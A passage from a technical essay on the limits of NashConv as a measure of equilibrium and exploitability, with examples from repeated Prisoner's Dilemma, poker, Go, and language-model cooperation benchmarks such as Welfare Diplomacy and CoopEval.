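Row does better with down whatever Column does, and Column's best response to down is right, so the only equilibrium pays each player 100. If they play up and left instead, each gets 1. Row could gain 0.01 by switching and Column could gain nothing, so NashConv is 0.01. This doesn't include the 99 that Column could gain by moving to right after Row switched.

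If NashConv were slightly lower in this game, below 0.0099, Row would have to choose down and Column would have to choose right more than 99.99% of the time. But that threshold depends on the payoffs. Changing 1.01 to 1.0001 would lower it to about 0.0001.

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) studies how small the deviation gains must be to guarantee that a profile is near an exact equilibrium. The number of digits of precision required grows only polynomially with the size of the game when there are two players, but it can grow exponentially when there are three or more.

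The proof constructs a four-player game with a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, player 1 chooses two particular actions with tiny probabilities, the second twice as likely as the first. Both probabilities are proportional to 1/2^(2^m), the result of starting with 1/2 and squaring m times. Player 4 earns 1 for correctly guessing which of the two actions player 1 will take, so in equilibrium it always guesses the second.

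Now suppose player 4 always guesses the first action, which it never does in the equilibrium. Its policy is then as far from the equilibrium as it can be, but it loses less than 1/2^(2^m) in payoff. The other players still can't gain by deviating, because player 4's choice doesn't affect their payoffs. For m = 10, player 4's gain from switching back is below 10⁻³⁰⁸. For m = 11, standard double-precision arithmetic would round it to 0.

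The payoffs in this game hardly change, but we can add a bystander whose payoff changes a lot. The bystander makes no decisions and gets 1 if player 4 guesses the second action and 0 otherwise. The bystander's payoff falls from 1 to 0, while NashConv stays as tiny as before.

This construction is artificial, and ordinary games probably don't need such extreme precision. But an evaluator may have no practical way to check how far a profile is from equilibrium. For three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis show that approximating an actual equilibrium is at least as hard as a problem about sums of square roots that had been open since the 1970s. Ganzfried knew of no exact algorithm that could solve even three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, where each player has only 20 decision points. So there was no exact equilibrium to compare with the profile whose largest deviation gain was 0.0016.

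### Cooperation with a known last round

A profile that is far from every exact equilibrium can also be much better for the players. Suppose two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, will last exactly N rounds. Both use grim trigger, which is an exact equilibrium for patient players when the game has no fixed end.

Here, each player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate. Defecting one round earlier would gain 2 and then lose 2, and defecting before that would be worse. NashConv is therefore 4 for the whole game, or 4/N per round, which is 0.4 for ten rounds, 0.04 for 100 and 0.004 for 1,000.

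Every exact equilibrium of this game leads to defection in all N rounds. If an equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player might cooperate. A player who might cooperate in that round could gain at least 1 by defecting instead, and would lose nothing afterwards because both players already defect in every later round.

In a 100-round game, full cooperation therefore has a NashConv of 0.04 per round, while the defection that every exact equilibrium produces has a NashConv of 0. A researcher who treated values below 0.05 as close enough to equilibrium would accept both, so a low value doesn't indicate whether the agents are cooperative.

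NashConv also doesn't depend on how long the players cooperate. Suppose they agree to cooperate for the first k rounds and then defect, with grim trigger as the punishment for defecting early. The only profitable deviation is to defect in round k, which gains 2 whatever k is. For a 100-round game, the results are:

| Rounds of cooperation | Average payoff per player | NashConv per round |
|---|---|---|
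| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 100, with grim trigger | 3 | 0.04 |
| 100, unconditionally | 3 | 4 |

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, found the same pattern in a model of an industry. Firms choose how much to produce in each of a fixed number of periods, and their total output sets the price. If the firms are satisfied with getting close to their best responses, and the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are near-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. But if there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every near-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome, so accepting small deviation gains doesn't always allow collusion.

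### Units and totals

The two grim-trigger players have a NashConv of 4 if we add up their payoffs over the 100 rounds, and 0.04 if we average them. *Computing Nash Equilibria* points out that the exact equilibria are the same in either unit. Expressing the gain as a percentage of the payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because adding a constant such as 1,000 to every payoff would make the same gain look trivial without changing the equilibria or NashConv.

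Researchers can make values easier to compare by rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1. But one extreme payoff can then make every other difference look small. In the game with up and down, rescaling reduces the NashConv of the bad profile from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though each player gets only 1% of what it could.

In a general-sum game, each player's payoffs can also have their own units. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, NashConv is 1 when Row alone cooperates and 1 when Column alone cooperates. Multiplying only Row's payoffs by ten raises the first value to 10 and leaves the second at 1, although neither player has any reason to act differently. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where both players' payoffs must share a scale to cancel.

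Sums and averages can also hide one player's large gain, and adding players who have nothing to gain lowers the average without making the profile more stable. Reporting each player's gain separately would avoid this without extra computation, because sums and averages are calculated from the individual gains.

### Learned best responses

Computing a deviation gain exactly requires finding the best possible policy, which normally means working through the whole game. This is impossible for games as large as Go or no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues proposed training an opponent to approximate the best response instead.

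They froze the agent they wanted to test, which turned the game into a single-player learning problem. They then trained an opponent with a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Before each move in a card game, the opponent samples hands the agent might hold, given the agent's policy and its play so far. It searches ahead from each sampled hand and uses the results to choose its move. A neural network trained on these searches and the outcomes of the games guides later searches.

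A learned opponent can't do better than a true best response. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on NashConv, and the true value may be much higher. Timbers and colleagues checked their estimates where exact values were available:

| Game | Agent tested | Estimate | Exact NashConv | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained with A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
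| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |
| Texas hold'em | Random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |

Local best response, an older method for poker, searches only a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will only call after that. It found 99% of the exact value for the agent that always calls, but only 65% for the random agent. An estimate's shortfall depends on how well the search method suits the agent, so an agent can look safe merely because it is hard to learn against.

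In chess, the learned opponent could exploit an agent trained on 50,000 batches of games, but not one trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won by chance against the longer-trained agent, and so had no successes to learn from. The agent couldn't beat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish, so the opponent's failure to exploit it is weak evidence that it was safe from exploitation.

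In Go, the method did find a serious flaw. The agent had won every game against two established Go programs, but the learned opponent steered it into positions where it predicted a win with high confidence, passed, and then lost. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, but the rules used for computer Go don't provide for removing them.

Learning a best response is also slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second.

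### Exact values in larger games

Most earlier papers on learning algorithms for games with hidden information gave exact values only for small games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states (situations that a player can tell apart). For larger games, researchers relied on learned opponents or matches between agents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact values for five two-player zero-sum games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on nine-cell boards in which the players can't see each other's moves.

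They represented each policy by the probabilities of a player's possible sequences of moves, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. They also calculated payoffs as needed instead of storing them all. Computing a best response then requires one pass through each player's information states, and the whole calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

Rudolph and colleagues used these exact values to compare seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, each lasting 10 million steps. They used 5,250 runs to look for good settings and the other 1,750 to evaluate the best settings. Four of the algorithms, including neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, were designed for games like these. The other three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to good results.

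None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones. The general-purpose algorithms worked best with settings that encouraged much more random play than the defaults in common software, which may explain why they had looked weak in earlier comparisons. PSRO mostly did badly. In the four board games, its median exploitability across the settings tried was about 0.99 or higher, where 1 is the worst possible and corresponds to a NashConv of 2. Training each new policy for longer didn't help.

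Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar, dozens of variants of the specialised algorithms remain untested, and all the algorithms might have improved with more training. The exact values still show how safe the trained agents were, because the games are zero-sum.

### Deviations from a fixed list

Another way to save computation is to check only whether players could gain by switching to a policy on a fixed list. This also gives a lower bound on NashConv, and the bound can be 0 for a profile that is easy to exploit.

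PSRO's pool of policies is a list of this kind. In double oracle, the older algorithm on which PSRO is based, each new policy is a best response to an equilibrium of the game restricted to the pool. At that equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another policy in the pool, so NashConv restricted to the pool is 0 by construction. For example, if the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both players to play paper. But either player could gain 1 by switching to scissors, so the full NashConv is 2. Testing the PSRO agents only against their own pools could likewise have given values near 0 for agents that were almost as exploitable as possible.

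In a general-sum game, the list of policies considered can determine whether cooperation appears to be an equilibrium. Suppose an evaluator of the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma considers only grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. If both players use grim trigger, each earns 300. A player who switched to unconditional cooperation would still earn 300, and one who switched to unconditional defection would earn only 5 + 99 = 104. The restricted NashConv is therefore 0. If the evaluator adds a policy that follows grim trigger but always defects in round 100, it rises to 4.

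The shorter list of deviations is reasonable if the agents can't count rounds, because then they can't tell which round is last. If they can count, the restricted value is 0 only because the evaluator left out the one kind of deviation that increases an agent's payoff.

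## What other measures say about the same agents

Even if an evaluator includes every possible deviation, NashConv covers only what players could gain by switching alone within one profile. Four other measures bear more directly on robustness or cooperativeness, and each answers a different question:

- Payoff or welfare in self-play: how well do copies of an agent, or agents that trained together, do with each other?
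- Worst-case payoff: how little can the agent end up with, whatever its partner does? The natural comparison is the security value, the most that any policy could guarantee.
- The partner's best payoff: how much can a self-interested partner get, and what does the agent get when that happens?
- Payoff against stated partners: how well does the agent do with a particular list or population of other players?

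### Four policies compared

These measures can give conflicting results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with very patient players. In the table below, the first three policies play copies of themselves. The fourth plays a partner that defects in every second round. It always cooperates with this partner, but would defect forever if the partner defected more often. Payoffs are averages per round, rounded.

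| Policy | NashConv of its pair | Payoff in its pair | Worst case | Partner's best payoff | Agent's payoff then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tolerating defection every second round | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

Three of the policies come from pairs with a NashConv of 0, but their payoffs in those pairs range from 1 to 3, and a partner can get anything from 1 to 4 when playing against them. All three guarantee about 1, the security value, so worst-case payoff distinguishes only the unconditional cooperator from the other policies. Payoff in the pair doesn't distinguish unconditional cooperators from grim-trigger players, because both earn 3.

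The partner's best payoff is different for all four policies, but it is hard to interpret alone. It is lowest for the unconditional defector, whose partner can get at most 1 per round. It is 3 for grim trigger, but it would also be 3 for an agent that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate, since a partner that always defects would get 5 half the time and 1 the other half. When the partner plays its best response, the coin-tosser would average 0.5, while the grim-trigger player gets 3.

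The last column shows the coin-tosser's weakness, but it assumes a self-interested partner. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects, and after that cooperates in two rounds out of five, chosen at random. Defecting against it earns 2.6 on average, so a self-interested partner cooperates and both get 3, as with grim trigger. Only the worst-case payoff distinguishes this agent from grim trigger, because a partner that always defects holds it to 0.6.

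Vulnerability, an agent's payoff in the pair minus its worst-case payoff, can also mislead here. It is 2 for the grim-trigger player and 0 for the unconditional defector, although both have a worst case of about 1. The grim-trigger player is rated more vulnerable only because it earns more with its usual partner. Comparing the worst case with the security value avoids penalising an agent for this.

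Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for learning algorithms. An algorithm should earn nearly as much as a best response would against a stated class of opponents, and at least about its security value against all others. Subject to both conditions, it should do nearly as well as possible in self-play. Their algorithm met these requirements when the stated class was stationary opponents, which never change how they play.

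In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional defection satisfies the first two requirements but fails the third. Grim trigger satisfies the second and third but fails the first, because it earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5 by defecting. An algorithm that meets all three must exploit unconditional cooperators while cooperating with its own copies. An algorithm can therefore score well against the stated partners by lowering their payoffs, which an evaluator won't notice without recording those payoffs too.

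### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measures both the self-play welfare and the exploitability of language models. It modifies Diplomacy, a game in which seven players fight over supply centres. In the modified version, each player earns points every winter equal to the centres it holds minus the military units it keeps, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can score well by disarming, but a player without units can't defend its centres.

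In a simplified version, the players can agree to disarm in a particular year and to seize the centres of anyone who breaks the agreement. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, with six or more players, this is a Nash equilibrium for almost any choice of year, and that the players do better the earlier they disarm. NashConv is therefore 0 whether they disarm in the first year or the last. Disarming early is harder to sustain, because a player who cheats has time to rearm and the others have to coordinate their punishment.

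For the self-play score, seven copies of a model played the full game for ten in-game years, exchanging messages before they moved. Mukobi and colleagues multiplied together the seven players' average points per year and took the seventh root, so if any player averages zero points, the score is zero. GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that moved at random, but many of the other models didn't.

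To measure exploitability, the researchers replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter began by playing like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a policy trained for ordinary Diplomacy and started seizing centres. When it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed and collected points. Its score was the difference between its points and those of an ordinary player in the same seat.

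A single exploiter could profit. The models disarmed even when a neighbour was clearly behaving aggressively, left themselves open to obvious attacks, and rarely organised a joint defence. They also kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks began. Their high welfare in self-play depended on nobody attacking, so they resembled the unconditional cooperators in the table more than the grim-trigger players.

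Adding a second exploiter lowered the exploitability score, although the two together conquered more of the map. They had to share the proceeds, and the score counted only the gain of the less successful one, so it was a poor guide to the harm done to everyone else. The scores were also rough, because each group of exploiters played only one game and followed a fixed plan that a better exploiter might have improved on. All the models are long out of date, but few later studies have tested deterrence in such a rich game.

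### Efficient teams and safe teams

Savcı used the same two kinds of measurement to compare methods for training fair teams in the game where six agents share 100 units of a resource. Savcı first measured how much of the resource each team received without a defector, then trained a defector against the team. As before, c is the fraction wasted when several agents claim the same unit, and ρ is 1 if the defector gets a fair share and 6 if it takes everything.

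| Training method | Share of the resource received, no defector | ρ with a trained defector |
|---|---|---|
| GGF | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| FEN | 0.68 to 0.98 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| SOTO | 1 − c | 1.0 |
| Savcı's method | 0.98 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

GGF rewards a team according to a welfare measure that gives most weight to its worst-off members. Its agents learned to yield every time, which wastes none of the resource but lets a lone defector take all of it. SOTO, which trains agents to be selfish first and fair later, produced agents that claim every time. A defector gains no advantage over them, but they destroy 90% of the resource when c is 0.9.

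The wasteful team would score better on NashConv. If everyone else claims at every step, an agent that yields gets nothing, so no agent can gain by switching and NashConv is 0. In a team that always yields, each agent receives about 16.7 units but could take all 100 by claiming, so NashConv is about 500.

The three older methods had trained without defectors, so they started at a disadvantage. Savcı also gave them the same training against defectors, but this didn't solve the problem. Even the successful method looked much less safe against a defector that never gave way, so its low ρ in the table is not a worst-case guarantee.

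### Cooperation that doesn't depend on the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cooperative language models respond to incentives and partners at all. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose everything with probability p. To split the target equally, each player must contribute 20 units in total.

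The researchers first had each of five models play against copies of itself, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1. The table shows payoffs averaged over all levels, and the highest possible average is 25.5.

| Model | Groups reaching the target | Average payoff | Contribution per player at zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 20.9 |
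| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 37.4 |

Gemini and Grok have the same success rate, but Grok's players kept paying after the pool had reached the target. Four of the models contributed even at zero risk, where a contribution helps nobody. The prompt's wording may explain part of this, since it included the statement that the group "must" reach the target and gave players no goal of their own. When Huynh and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. They still paid about 20 each at a risk of 10%, where everyone would do better on average by paying nothing.

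Next, each model played alongside five scripted partners. The models played a best response in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute the equal split. They seem to have played a best response only when it matched their usual behaviour.

Six Gemini players always reached the target at the risk levels used for these tests, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players nearly always contributed exactly 2 per round, which left no surplus to make up for the last round, when Qwen usually contributed nothing.

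Huynh and colleagues also worked out the equilibria of the game, so we can tell what NashConv would have been. At a risk of 90%, six players who each contribute 20 have a NashConv of 0 and keep 20 each. If one of them holds back its last 2 units, the pool reaches only 118, and the other five expect to keep only 2 each. The player who held back expects to keep 2.2, which is also less than 20, so a search for the partner's best response would never have found this behavior. Huynh and colleagues found the problem only because they tested particular partners.

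Suppose instead that one player contributes 22. The pool reaches 122, so the group can absorb one missed payment of 2. But each of the six players could pay 2 less without missing the target, so NashConv rises to 12. In the experiment, groups of Claude players, which contributed slightly more than necessary, coped better with a Qwen player than groups of Gemini players did.

These results come from one game, played ten times per condition, with prompts only in English. The players had to add up the pool themselves, so some of the overpayment may be due to arithmetic errors.

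### Results depend on the partners

Testing an agent with particular partners can reveal weaknesses that other measures miss, but the choice of partners can also determine which agent scores higher. If half the partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate and half always defect, an unconditional defector averages 3 and a grim-trigger player averages 2. If grim-trigger players replace the unconditional cooperators, the defector's average drops to 1 while the grim-trigger player's stays at 2.

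Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies and found that they did about as well as the best of those strategies, or better. This is good evidence of all-round competence, but it doesn't settle how well an agent would do with its real partners. The average depends on how common each kind of strategy is in the tournament, and the real partners may be quite different.

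In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's performance in general-sum games can be measured only relative to a population. They had six language models play each other in four social dilemmas, with and without arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeating the game or letting players sign contracts. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

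They scored each model twice. The first score was its average across all match-ups, with every model equally common. The second was how well it did in a simulated population after models that earned more had become more common. In a public goods game with contracts, the small model Qwen-30B came second in the original population and second to last in the final one. Across the repeated games, the population's average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as less successful models died out.

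A high score isn't necessarily a sign of cooperativeness either. In the games with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is more than each player gets when everyone cooperates. The players can't all score that high, so part of its score came from taking advantage of other models. In the final population, where it met fewer models that it could take advantage of, it averaged 1.00. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up only three times, so their aggregated results are more reliable than the ranking in any single game.

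### Worst cases and welfare standards

A worst-case measure doesn't require a list of partners, but it can be far too pessimistic. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, when the risk is 90%, a player who contributes nothing expects to keep at least 4 units, and no policy guarantees more. A player who contributes 20 may expect to keep only 2 if the others don't pay. If all six players chose the safest policy, they would expect 4 units each, instead of the 20 each would keep if they all contributed 20. The worst case is a sensible measure for an agent that may face hostile partners, but a poor way to choose between agents that will mostly meet reasonable ones. Piche and colleagues, who trained language models to reciprocate, tested them against greedy and learning opponents instead.

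Measuring welfare requires deciding how to weigh one player's payoff against another's. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios based on six simple games, compares three ways of doing this: the total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player, and the product of the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs. All three favour the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. The rest are all versions of Chicken, where the total payoff can be as high when one driver gives way as when both do, while the other two measures favour both giving way.

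*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests models as buyers and sellers. Changing the measure reordered only models that were almost tied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on total welfare, 0.43 to 0.41, but slightly behind on the benchmark's own score, which also rewards finishing on time. The choice of measure matters much more when players disagree about which outcome is fair, as in the concert game.

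Counting cooperative actions avoids the need to compare payoffs between players. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues designed scenarios in which they knew beforehand which behaviour was cooperative, and scored agents by how many players adopted it. This works only if the supposedly cooperative action leaves the group better off. In the shared-pool game, contributing looks cooperative at any level of risk, but at a risk of 10%, players keep 20 each if they all contribute their share and can expect to keep 36 each if nobody contributes.

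The names of these measures can be as misleading as the word "exploitability". *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses "robustness" for how often a team cooperates immediately after the other team defects. An unconditional cooperator gets a perfect score, and a grim-trigger player gets zero. *SODE* (2026) measures how much more often an agent cooperates with generous partners than with exploitative ones, so unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors both score zero. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes an "exploit rate", which measures how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative partner, not how vulnerable the agent is to exploitation.

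### What to report with NashConv

A NashConv value is hard to interpret without a description of the game. Evaluators should report the payoffs and their units, the game's length, and whether the players know which round is last. A known last round is enough to give two patient grim-trigger players a NashConv above 0.

The evaluator should also say who moves or commits first, what each player can see, and whether the players share any signals. Any of these can change NashConv, as the visible coin did in matching pennies.

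The evaluator should also say which deviations the calculation allowed: every possible policy, the policies on a fixed list, or whatever a learning algorithm managed to find. All of these usually let one player switch at a time. Liu and colleagues also measure what groups could gain by switching together, averaged over the members of the group. In their version of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this changes which outcome looks most stable:

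| Outcome | Total payoff | Largest gain for one player | Largest average gain for any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss decides who cooperates | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A group can consist of one player, so the last column is never lower than the one before it. Two defectors who can plan together would each gain 0.4 by cooperating.

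Liu and colleagues use the term exploitability–welfare frontier for the curve showing the highest total payoff available at each permitted deviation gain. The curve rises in the Prisoner's Dilemma but is flat in the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium. An evaluator could use it to see how much welfare a trained group is missing at its current level of stability. The curve may set too high a standard for agents that act independently, because Liu and colleagues let the players coordinate through a shared signal. It is also hard to compute in many large games.

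Finally, the evaluator should name the policies in the profile and report how each agent does with other partners. For two drivers who both keep left, a full report would give a NashConv of 0 and explain that the drivers choose sides once, simultaneously and without signals, and that either can switch alone. It would also show that each driver gets a payoff of 1 with the other and 0 with a driver who keeps right.
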